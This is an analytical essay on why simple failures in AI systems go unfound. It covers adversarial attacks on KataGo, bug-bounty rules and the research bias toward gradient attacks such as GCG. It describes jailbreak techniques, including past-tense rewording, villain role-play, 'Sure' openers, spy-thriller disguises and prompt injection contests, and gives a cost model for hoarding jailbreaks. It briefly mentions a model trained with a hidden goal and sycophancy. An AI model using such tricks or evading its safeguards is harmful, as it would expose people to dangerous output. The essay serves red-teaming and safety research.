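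The plan won all 1,000 games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. When KataGo examined about 4,000 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than any human, the plan won 97 per cent of games. At ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour even on expensive home hardware, the plan still won 72 per cent of 50 games. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, shows cases in which KataGo examined a billion positions and still failed to find the right move.

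The attacker is otherwise a terrible player. Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it convincingly, according to *Human games*, another page of the site. People can also learn the plan. A Go expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

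By then, enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo and analysing games with it for about three years, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of the trick. KataGo had also played a huge number of games against itself. Its public training run, which began in November 2020, had produced more than 106 million games by November 2026, but that total includes several years after the discovery.

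A lost game is obvious, so the chain must have broken at the first step, triggering the failure. Human players want to win or improve, so they play moves that would be good against a strong opponent, and the ring plan is bad against almost anyone except a Go program. Self-play has a similar limitation. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) suggests that a program has little reason to explore if it only ever meets an opponent with its own strength and way of reasoning. All those games kept covering the same kinds of position. Finding the plan took a deliberate search that used about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

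KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with such rings. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023. But Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further, and it began winning again. Tseng and colleagues later tested other defences. They alternated nine rounds of attack and defence, and built a new Go program on a different type of neural network, the vision transformer, to see whether KataGo's design caused the weakness.

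| Program attacked | Positions examined per move | Win rate of the ring attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo trained on rings, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on rings, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

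Every row after the first shows an attacker that the researchers had trained further against a defended or redesigned program. The defences made attacks harder but not impossible. One new attacker won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round version when that version examined 512 positions per move, but only 4 per cent when it examined 4,096. Most of the successful attacks used a ring that differed from earlier rings in ways a human player would hardly notice. The researchers also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo pointlessly gave away two stones.

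KataGo's training run switched to transformer networks in August 2026. The new networks are stronger, but that is little reassurance, because the ring plan beat the old networks when they were already far stronger than any human.

### "Given enough eyeballs"

Programmers have their own version of the intuition: "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow." Eric Raymond wrote this in his 1997 essay *The Cathedral and the Bazaar* and named it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds, who started Linux. Raymond was writing about open-source software, whose code anyone can read. He argued that if enough people test a program and work on its code, somebody will soon identify almost any problem, and the fix will be obvious to somebody.

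Two flaws that became public in 2014 are the usual counterexamples to the idea that heavy use exposes simple failures. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypted a large part of the web's traffic. A computer could send a server a very short message, claim that it was up to 64 kilobytes long, and get back that much of the server's memory, sometimes including passwords and encryption keys. The faulty version came out in March 2012, and the flaw became public in April 2014. Shellshock was a flaw in Bash, a program that runs typed commands on most Unix-like systems. Under certain conditions, Bash also ran commands that an attacker had hidden in stored text. The flaw dated from 1989 and stayed hidden for 25 years.

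Defenders of the law can reply that few people were examining this code. Jim Zemlin, then head of the Linux Foundation, said in 2015 that in such cases the eyeballs "weren't really looking". But if the law holds only for people who are actively searching, it no longer predicts that popular products will be safe. Millions of people used OpenSSL every day without knowing it, but their browsers never sent a message with a false length, so their use tested the library only on the inputs it was built for.

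A 2017 RAND study by Ablon measured how long software flaws stay secret after somebody finds them. Federal Times reported that the study covered more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40 per cent of which were still unknown to the public. On average, 6.9 years passed between the private discovery of a flaw and its publication. Infowarrior's *The Life and Times of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Their Exploits*, which reproduces the main findings, adds that a quarter of the flaws stayed secret for less than about a year and a half and another quarter for more than nine and a half years. These figures measure the disclosure lag, which starts when the first person finds a flaw, so the flaws had been in the software for longer.

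Independent rediscovery was rare, at 5.7 per cent a year according to Herr and Ablon's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure*, which cautions that the result depends heavily on the length of time examined. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the risk over the first ninety days below 1 per cent. It also notes that the dataset is small and may be unusual, and that it measures how often flaws became public, not how often a rival found them in secret. The 5.7 per cent therefore leaves out people who find a flaw and keep quiet about it, as does the record of jailbreaks. The flaws were also the kind that governments might want to keep for their own use, and an intelligence agency has most reason to keep flaws that others are unlikely to find.

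### What cheaper searching turned up in 2026

The number of known software flaws rose sharply in 2026, when AI made searching for them much easier. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded flaws between January and mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck says researchers found most of them with the help of AI. If use had already exposed most software flaws, this extra searching would have found few new ones.

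Flaw counts also rose sharply at individual companies. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in June, a monthly record at the time (Baba Aissa, 2026, *« La boîte de Pandore est ouverte »*). In July it disclosed 642, nearly five times as many as a year earlier, while Oracle went from 309 fixes to 1,449 (Olivier, 2026, *L'IA débusque deux fois plus de failles de sécurité que l'an dernier*).

People and machines searched the code of Windows and Oracle's databases more thoroughly, while the number of users did not grow fivefold in a year. Many of these flaws must therefore have stayed hidden because nobody had searched thoroughly enough. Some will be in recent code, since AI has also made it faster to write new software, but that can hardly explain a fivefold rise in the flaws found in such old products.

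The overall count depends on who is counting and how quickly. The US government's National Vulnerability Database had recorded only 45,207 flaws by early August. Some recorded flaws are not real. *« Aucun risque pour la sécurité »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes how an AI invented a flaw in the database program SQLite. The flaw received the maximum severity score of 10, and American and Dutch security agencies passed the warning on before SQLite's creator got it withdrawn. The numbers from Microsoft and Oracle are safer evidence because they count real flaws that the companies' engineers fixed.

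The newly found flaws are not mostly trivial either. A VulnCheck study described in *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles* found that attackers exploit 1.3 per cent of the flaws discovered by AI, about the same share as for flaws discovered in other ways.

### How chatbots differ from software

In one respect, heavy use exposes failures better in chatbots than in software. Anyone might trigger a chatbot failure by accident, for example by asking a question in the past tense, but nobody sends a Heartbleed message that way. People therefore trigger simple chatbot failures far more often, and several people may find the same one. Different people independently found both the weakness to rare languages and the repeated-word trick within months of each other, which is much faster than RAND's 5.7 per cent a year. But these failures were all published, and easily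 found failures are bound to be over-represented among published ones.

Faults are harder to recognise in a chatbot than in a server. A server that reveals the contents of its memory is clearly broken, and an engineer can confirm the fault by resending the same message. A chatbot's answers vary, and whether it should have refused a request can depend on who is asking and why. Security experts who knew exactly what Fable 5 had done still disagreed about whether it was a failure. An automated search for software flaws can check many of its finds by running the program, but a search for chatbot failures usually needs other models to judge the answers, and their verdicts can differ widely, as they did in the past-tense study. The surge of 2026 is therefore a reason to expect that more searching would uncover more simple failures in chatbots, but it is not a basis for estimating how many.

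AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas Bash kept the same faulty lines of code for 25 years. People therefore have little time to find a failure in any one model, but the failure may carry over to the next one, as the past-tense weakness did.

Finally, software flaws are easier to separate and fix than failures in a neural network. OpenSSL's programmers fixed Heartbleed with a few lines of code that compare a message's claimed length with its real length. In a neural network, it is often unclear where one failure ends and the next begins, so it is also hard to estimate how many remain. After KataGo's developer trained it to handle one kind of ring, it still lost to a slightly different one.

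## Why researchers look for clever attacks

Users rarely report a failure that looks like a normal answer, so finding such failures is mostly left to people who search for them deliberately. According to the search-bias argument, researchers put most of their effort into technically elaborate attacks and leave many plain ones untried. The order of discovery fits this argument. In July 2023, Zou and colleagues published Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an algorithm that finds a string of apparently meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The past-tense trick, which needs no algorithm, appeared a year later.

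GCG relies on the *gradient*, a calculation of how small changes to the numbers inside a model would change its output. Computing it requires access to the model's weights. At each step, the algorithm uses the gradient to choose promising token swaps, tries them, and keeps the best. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) puts the search at 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix.

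### What researchers have reason to prefer

Reviewers at academic conferences want to know what is new about a method. A new optimisation algorithm comes with a derivation and results showing that it beats earlier algorithms, while an attack that only changes the tense of a request can look like an anecdote. A researcher who needs publications therefore has reason to work on the algorithm.

Benchmarks strengthen this preference by making some kinds of progress easy to measure. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) complain in *AttackBench* that researchers keep proposing gradient-based attacks on image classifiers and using different experimental set-ups to show that the newest one is the best. They propose a common benchmark that compares these attacks fairly, but it still excludes attacks that aren't gradient-based.

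Experts may also dismiss a simple idea because it seems too obvious to work. A researcher who thinks of changing a request's tense may assume that the developer's testers already tried it, and the idea goes untested if everyone assumes the same. This cause is the hardest to document because dismissed ideas leave no record.

Researchers prefer clever attacks partly because of earlier work on images. Nasr and colleagues recount that, in that work, algorithms that needed little computation broke defences far more effectively than any person could. Researchers then tried automated attacks on language models. These worked less well, because text consists of separate tokens and a small change in wording can have large, unpredictable effects. The attacks were slow and needed a lot of computation, and skilled people working by trial and error routinely did better.

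### Knocking over the stop sign

Researchers inside the field were criticising its priorities before chatbots became popular. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined work on *adversarial examples*, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err. They found that well over fifty papers on defences used much the same rules. The attacker receives a random image *x* with the correct label *y* and may add a change δ, chosen to solve

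maximise *L*(*x* + δ, *y*) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ < ε.

Here *L* measures how wrong the model's answer is, ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and ε is a small limit on that size. Researchers usually justify the limit by saying that a person should not notice the change. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system whose attackers would have to stay within this limit and found none.

A common example in these papers is an attacker who alters a stop sign almost invisibly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made models slightly less accurate on ordinary images,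 and so more vulnerable to this attack than undefended models.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the leading defence for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Many researchers had tried to break that defence under the standard rules, which limit the size of the change to an image, and nobody had succeeded. Gilmer and colleagues ignored that limit and required only that a person could still read the digit. When they altered the background around the digit, the model got every image wrong. They also tried drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle, which requires no knowledge of the model. The model made a mistake after a median of six tries.

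This is the clearest case of search bias in the older literature, since many experts had missed an attack that takes no expertise. Judging the defence by this attack is a little unfair, because its designers built it only to resist small changes. But the many follow-up attempts had also tried only small changes.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper and a pioneer of this research, disagreed with part of it. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether an attacker can find them predictably, repeat them, and use them on several models. A gradient-based attack may be dangerous even if it exploits only a tiny set of inputs, because it finds them reliably. Goodfellow and two colleagues had proposed the small-change rules as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder problems. In the joint paper, he and his co-authors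 concede that the solutions mostly have not carried over. They also note that measurable rules make follow-up research easier, which helps explain why so many papers adopted them.

### "Real attackers guess"

Four years later, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) examined what attackers do in practice. The project grew out of a research seminar where people from industry kept saying that "real attackers guess". The team, which included staff from Meta and the security company Norton, first searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved gradients or adversarial examples.

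The researchers then obtained data from a commercial detector of phishing websites, fake pages that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. Apruzzese and colleagues went through them by hand and found that the vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used simple tricks known for decades.

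Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team was the first to submit and the winners were the last. A method that saves queries may therefore take more of the attacker's time, which the researchers consider more important than the number of queries.

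One survey included 1,549 papers from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Of these, 88 were about attacks on machine learning or defences against them. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in money, and none counted human effort. All but ten covered only deep learning, although real detectors combine it with simpler methods. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has four layers, and few attacks reach the last one, where deep learning is most useful.

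These counts show that researchers neglected the attacker's costs, but they don't separate elaborate attacks from plain ones. They also end before ChatGPT appeared, so they aren't direct evidence of how people study chatbots. The evidence about real attackers is also incomplete, because an attack that used gradients might leave no recognisable trace. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they "cannot prove (yet)" whether real attackers compute gradients. The criticism is still current in network security, where *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients.

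### Optimised suffixes against a change of tense

The past-tense study provides the best direct comparison for chatbots. Andriushchenko and Flammarion took existing GCG suffixes, each optimised for a particular request on the open model Vicuna, and tried them on two OpenAI models. The table gives the share of requests that succeeded, according to the Llama-3 judge.

| Model | GCG suffixes built on Vicuna | Past-tense rewording |
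|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 65% |

The elaborate attack and the plain one worked equally well on the older model. On the newer model, the elaborate attack had almost stopped working, but the plain one still worked. Andriushchenko and Flammarion conclude that developers can patch known attacks while their models remain vulnerable to new ones.

The suffixes were at a disadvantage, however, because they were built for a different model and were already public, so OpenAI could have prepared for them. An elaborate attack aimed directly at GPT-4o did much better. The same two researchers had published it with Francesco Croce earlier in 2024. It combines a detailed prompt template with random search, and it succeeded on all 50 requests in a standard set. The past-tense method also reached 100 per cent on that set, but needed up to 100 tries per request. The comparison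 with the suffixes therefore doesn't show that plain attacks are stronger in general.

Protection against a famous, elaborate attack may not help against an obscure, plain one. For example, the research model R2D2 was trained specifically against the GCG attack, yet rephrasing harmful requests in the past tense raised the share it answered from 21 to 56 per cent, as scored by the same judge. If defenders train on the attacks that researchers publish, models will be less able to withstand the kinds that researchers tend to overlook.

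### Too many plain ideas

A rival explanation is that there may be so many simple ideas that even an unbiased and energetic search would miss most of those that work. A vocabulary of 3,000 common words gives 2.4 × 10¹⁷ possible five-word strings, and trying them all at a billion a day would take about 665,000 years. On this view, the past-tense trick looks obvious only in hindsight, because we compare it with the elaborate attacks people found and forget the thousands of equally simple ideas that do nothing.

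Most strings of words are nonsense, so counting ideas is fairer than counting strings. Suppose someone lists 300 plain ways to alter a request, such as changing its tense, language or genre, and tests each one on 100 requests, with 20 tries per request.

| Changes applied at once | Combinations | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 600,000 |
| Two | 44,850 | about 90 million |
| Three | about 4.5 million | about 9 billion |

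The first row requires little more than twice as many queries as a single GCG suffix, so the amount of computing can't explain why single changes went untried. The rival explanation is stronger for combinations. For single changes, it has to depend on the list being hard to write. Nobody knows whether a complete list would have 300 entries or 300,000, and anyone who writes one will leave out the changes they don't think of.

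The two explanations predict different results from testing simple ideas. If researchers have neglected these ideas, an hour spent testing them should currently find more new failures than an hour spent on elaborate attacks, and the advantage should shrink as more people test them. If there are just too many to test, an hour spent on them should find no more failures than an hour spent on elaborate attacks, and the rate of discovery should stay low and steady because each search hardly reduces the number of untested ideas.

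One could test this by giving two equally skilled teams the same models and number of hours. One team would try only plain wordings and the other would develop technical attacks. Both would write down every idea before trying it, because measuring the yield requires counting failures as well as successes. Published papers are a poor substitute, since they mostly report what worked. For example, Andriushchenko and Flammarion give results for the past and future tenses, but not for any other plain changes they may have tried first.

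Both explanations may be partly right. If there are very many simple ideas to test, researchers would also prefer an algorithm, because with one they at least know what to try next.

### Evidence against a bias

Leading machine learning conferences do publish plain attacks. The past-tense paper appeared at ICLR, and *Jailbroken*, with its Base64 examples, appeared at NeurIPS. Both papers, however, used their attacks to support a general point about how refusal training generalises. A researcher with an equally effective attack but no such point might have had more trouble getting it published, or might not have submitted it.

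Outside universities, hobbyists try plain prompts constantly. The people who wrote the jailbreaks that circulated on Discord and Reddit in 2023 were not competing on optimisation benchmarks. *Rare LLM behaviours*, a wiki on the forum LessWrong, collects oddities that insiders know but newcomers would not notice. For example, several GPT-5 models tend to mention goblins and gremlins, and Google's Gemma and Gemini models behave strangely when a conversation involves dates after their training ended. The wiki's founder wanted to turn the list into a reproducible test but had no time. In such cases people have already tried the plain prompts, but the results still need to be recorded and measured.

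The strongest counter-evidence is the October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the repeated-word finding. They tested 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

The researchers also held a contest for more than 500 people with $20,000 in prizes. The contestants attempted *prompt injection*, which means planting text in material that an AI agent reads so that the agent acts against its user's wishes. The researchers could compare the contestants with an automated search on a subset of the tasks. The search succeeded in 69 per cent of those cases, and the contestants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

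The contestants succeeded as a group, but most individual attempts failed. In one challenge, between 1.1 and 2.4 per cent of submissions against GPT-5 succeeded, depending on the settings. Even if each attempt has only a 1 per cent chance of success, 500 attempts are 99 per cent likely to include a success. The contestants' advantage may therefore be due as much to their number and variety as to their skill. This fits the rival explanation that the number of different ideas people try matters most.

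The contest also rewarded brevity. Every token reduced a contestant's score, and whoever found the shortest successful text for a challenge won $200. Short injections are not necessarily simple, and many of the successful texts imitated company policies or system messages. Still, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere organised this large manual search, and they advise anyone proposing a defence to spend time trying to break it by hand. The field's leading figures therefore know about the bias, if there is one. They complain that most evaluations still rely on old lists of prompts or on generic algorithms, which suggests that many of their colleagues have not changed their habits.

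### Machines that write ordinary prompts

A technically elaborate automated search can still look for plain inputs. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the investigator, to find prompts that make another, the target, behave in a chosen way. Several of the researchers work at Transluce, a non-profit lab that builds tools for examining AI systems.

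The researchers begin by reversing the normal task. They give the target a large number of prompts, record its answers, and train the investigator to guess the prompt from the answer. They then choose an answer that the target should not give, such as the opening of a reply that complies with a harmful request. The investigator proposes several prompts, and further training favours those that make the chosen answer more likely. The whole procedure tries to maximise

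*R* + β₁*H*₁ − β₂*H*₂.

*R* is the average logarithm of the probability that the target gives the chosen answer. *H*₁ measures how varied the prompts are, and *H*₂ is larger when they do not read like natural text. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much variety and fluency count. GCG has no penalty for unnatural text, so it often produces gibberish that a filter can easily detect.

If training puts too little weight on variety, the investigator tends to use one trick repeatedly. In one experiment, most of its prompts instructed the target to repeat the desired text. The researchers therefore ran the training several times and penalised prompts that resembled those from earlier rounds. This produced other strategies, such as listing topics that naturally lead up to the answer.

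With 25 candidate prompts per request, the investigator succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against the small open model Llama-3.1 8B, though Li and colleagues acknowledge that the judge gave some false positives. The prompts were readable and no longer than 128 tokens, but many used tricks that human jailbreakers had been using for years, such as telling the target to play a villain or to begin its answer with "Sure".

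The searches for false statements produced questions that were more ordinary. One was which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and the target's answer supported the myth that red angers bulls. At least one of 25 prompts succeeded for 85 per cent of the misconceptions on the list.

Transluce later concentrated on realistic prompts and rare behaviours. According to the lab's summary on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, it developed a way to calculate a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model shows a behaviour described in words. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) shows what such searches can find. It catalogues more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, each set off by a single message.

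The team used two kinds of search. One uses access to the model's internals to gradually change a prompt towards one that produces the behaviour. The other generates and tests prompts in bulk. Another model judges each answer using a list of yes-or-no questions. The search tends to exploit any gap in that list. An early list for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as a match. People therefore reviewed the results by hand, and a language model revised the questions until the verdicts consistently matched the reviewers'. Finally, the team grouped similar prompts and sampled many new answers to estimate how often each behaviour occurs.

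Some results are harmless, such as inventing a name for the user or answering an English question about a moral dilemma in Russian. Others are serious. One model described a ritual of self-injury to a user who had asked for a meaningful way to seal a promise with a friend. Another made a sexual advance in reply to a question about cleaning kitchen tiles. Some of these behaviours occur in only 1 per cent of answers.

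These findings support the search-bias argument, because a team that looked for ordinary prompts found many that trigger unwanted behaviour. But the 1,300 total includes trivial oddities and combines results from six models, so it is not a count of simple safety failures. There is also no comparable figure from an equally large search using elaborate attacks. And the team needed heavy automation to find these behaviours, as one would expect if the main obstacle is the number of possible prompts.

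### Do the machines inherit the habit?

Automated searchers learn from text that people wrote, so they could inherit people's preferences. Li and colleagues tested a similar possibility. They had trained their first investigator on WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations that may include users' jailbreaks. For comparison, they trained another on UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and tried both investigators' prompts on several models.

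| Model attacked | Trained on real chats | Trained on synthetic chats |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 98% | 88% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 28% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 16% | 8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% |

Both investigators had been trained against Llama-3.1 8B and could break it. Only the one trained on real chats had any success with Claude, which suggests that it had learned something useful from human users. It may have learned from their jailbreaks, or it may have benefited because real chats are more varied than synthetic ones. If it learned from the jailbreaks, it picked up the methods of ordinary users more than those of academics, and it would be better at varying old tricks than at finding new kinds. The automated attacker in the October 2025 study also tended to vary old tricks. One of its successful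 prompts presented a harmful request as research for a spy thriller, a disguise that people had used since the first months of ChatGPT.

*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an Anthropic agent that investigates a model which researchers have trained to pursue a hidden goal. The agent found the goal in only 13 per cent of attempts, partly because it fixated on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent, again because the agents tried more lines of enquiry.

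Anthropic released two tools to the public in late 2025. With Petri, a researcher writes a short scenario, one model plays the user over several messages, and another scores the conversation. With Bloom, the researcher describes a behaviour, and the tool writes many scenarios to measure how often that behaviour occurs. Both can produce wordings that the researcher would never have tried, but the researcher still chooses what to look for. Bloom could have measured the sycophancy that OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025, but only if someone had thought to test for it.

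## What happens after someone finds a simple failure

Anyone who finds a simple failure can report it to the developer, publish it, sell it or keep quiet. The choice affects how soon the developer fixes the failure and whether outsiders ever learn of it. AI companies rarely pay for such findings, so money influences the choice less than one might expect.

### What companies pay for

Many technology companies run *bug bounties*, programmes that reward outsiders for reporting faults. AI companies pay most for conventional security flaws, such as a bug that exposes customers' data. OpenAI now pays up to $172,000 for an exceptional flaw, which includes a basic reward of up to $100,000 plus bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

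Someone who reports an ordinary jailbreak usually receives no reward. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a Safety Bug Bounty for harmful behaviour that is not a conventional security flaw, but excluded jailbreaks (OpenAI, 2026). Getting ChatGPT to be rude, or to give information that is easy to find with a search engine, does not qualify. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific, practical fix.

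The other large companies have similar rules. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google's AI bounty pays for attacks that alter a victim's account or data, but Google wants people to report jailbreaks through each product's feedback function. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $250 to $30,000 for flaws in the assistant, but normally pays nothing for problems with the content of answers or for prompt injections that affect only the attacker. Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from its public security bounty and asks people to report them by email instead.

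OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks, mainly in biology. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to five biology questions in a new chat without triggering the moderation system. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 and made the programme permanent but private. Anthropic once offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, raised the maximum to $25,000 in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, and now pays up to $35,000.

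Judging by these rules, the finders of most of the failures described so far would have earned little in 2026.

| Failure | Likely reward in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Past-tense rewording | None, unless one prompt unlocked a whole set of biology questions |
| "Fix this code" | Anthropic would review it, but has announced no payment |
| Glitch token that only produces nonsense | None |
| Repeated word that releases private training data | Possibly some |

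The second row refers to a channel for hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, which Anthropic opened after the government's ban on the reporting platform HackerOne. The best guide to the last two rows is Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which rewarded people who extracted sensitive, non-public training data, but not people who found strange outputs with no plausible route to harm. Those rules covered AI until Google gave it a separate programme in 2025, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

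*Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) gives three reasons why Google excludes jailbreaks from its AI bug bounty. A jailbreak typically affects only the session of the person who uses it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it is hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw. There may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be impossible.

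The first reason is weak for dangerous subjects, because someone who obtains instructions for a weapon in a private session can use them to harm people elsewhere. The problem of duplicates is more serious, especially for simple failures. Transluce used largely automated methods to catalogue 1,300 odd behaviours that a plain message can set off. A company that paid $100 for each would owe $130,000. It could instead pay once for each underlying cause, as Anthropic already does for software flaws, but it is often unclear whether two failures in a neural network have the same cause. In 2024 Google planned to give researchers grants to study how to classify jailbreaks and recognise duplicates.

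Specialists can earn bounties of tens of thousands of dollars for a technique that few others could use, while someone who stumbles on a three-word bypass has no financial reason to report it. Bounties therefore add to the search bias discussed earlier.

Contests are another legal way to earn money, but they also increasingly favour technical skill. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a competition with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants had to hide instructions in material that an AI agent would read during a task. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that setting up such attacks takes much more expertise than fooling a chatbot, and that fewer people are now both able and willing to test the leading models. The best performer in the company's original contest, begun in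 2024, was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan has added challenges for beginners, partly to keep people like the lawyer involved.

### Terms of use and legal protection

Testing for jailbreaks may break a company's rules, since general terms of use commonly forbid bypassing safeguards. Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic purposes. Brown and Jaycox say these exceptions allow journalists, academics and security researchers to report flaws through the feedback buttons.

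Anthropic's public bounty includes a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. They must act in good faith, exploit a flaw only as far as needed to prove it exists, and tell nobody else about it until Anthropic gives written permission. Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher has met these conditions. In the same document, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks from the programme but invites people to report them by email, so it is unclear whether the promise covers someone who looks for jailbreaks. Microsoft's bounty terms also include a legal safe harbour.

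A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would not bring computer-crime charges over good-faith security research, but that policy concerns security flaws, and a chatbot's answer to a plainly worded question may not count as one. Prosecution still seems very unlikely for someone who only typed an ordinary sentence. Losing the account is a more realistic risk, and it matters to a researcher who needs the account for further work.

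Researchers who join a private programme get clearer permission to test, but they give up the right to disclose their findings freely. Participants in Anthropic's universal-jailbreak programme get free access to a model for testing, but must sign a non-disclosure agreement and may not reveal any jailbreak without consent, even after Anthropic has fixed it. OpenAI's biology programme also requires a non-disclosure agreement. Google asks only for reasonable notice before publication, a policy Brown and Jaycox summarise as "we buy bugs, not silence". Researchers who publish before Google has had time to fix the flaw lose the reward.

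Secrecy makes sense for a prompt that yields information about biological weapons. But it also means that a failure can be found and fixed without any public record. Outsiders then can't learn how long the failure existed or test whether it returns in a later model.

### Publishing or selling

If no bounty covers a finding, the finder loses no reward by publishing it and may gain recognition. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, published a paper on the past-tense trick at a leading conference. But readers can use a simple failure immediately, while an elaborate attack may take them weeks to reproduce. By publishing, the finder also publicly admits to having evaded a safeguard.

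A simple failure is hard to sell. A buyer will want to see it work, but a seller who reveals a three-word prompt has given away the product. The seller could show only the model's answer, but then the buyer has to trust that the answer is genuine. Even a hint about the method may let the buyer work out the rest.

Cheap alternatives also limit the price of a simple jailbreak. FAR.AI estimated that jailbreaking the weakest of four leading models would cost $24, so few people would probably pay much for a trick that works only on that model. According to SC Media's *ChatGPT jailbreak method uses virtual time travel to breach forbidden topics*, jailbreaks are a common topic on cybercrime forums, and the security company Pillar found that attacks on language models took 42 seconds on average. Simple one-step methods were the most popular. A technique that reliably defeated the strongest safeguards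 would presumably be worth far more but probably wouldn't be simple.

### Saving a jailbreak for a better model

Attackers may also keep quiet because they expect a jailbreak to become more useful later. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay from July 2026, calculates when an attacker would benefit from waiting. Suppose an attacker finds a jailbreak and waits Δ months to use it. In that time, the developer may fix the flaw, or a new AI model may not have it. The essay assumes that the chance of the jailbreak still working halves every *h* months.

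The benefit of waiting is that later models can do more. For the speed of improvement, the essay uses an estimate from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. That length has been doubling about every 4.3 months, and the essay calls the doubling time *τ*. It assumes that each doubling adds as much value as the jailbreak has today. A jailbreak that would earn $100 now would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. Compared with immediate use, the expected value of waiting is

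*U*(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/*h*) × (1 + Δ/*τ*).

If the attacker waits slightly longer, the value of a working jailbreak grows at a relative rate of 1/(*τ* + Δ), while the chance that it still works shrinks at a relative rate of (ln 2)/*h*. The best moment is when the two rates are equal:

Δ* = *h*/ln 2 − *τ*.

If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak immediately. With a constant half-life, the jailbreak lasts *h*/ln 2 on average, so waiting is better only if this average is longer than *τ*, the time AI capabilities take to double. With *τ* at 4.3 months, the half-life must be about three months or more.

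| Half-life | Best wait | Chance that it still works | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 months | About a day | 99% | 1.00 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.22 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.90 |

With a half-life of six months, the attacker gains 22 per cent on average but has a 40 per cent chance of getting nothing. A cautious attacker might not take that risk. The essay mentions an estimate that half of secret software flaws survive for about five years, which would make the best wait almost seven years.

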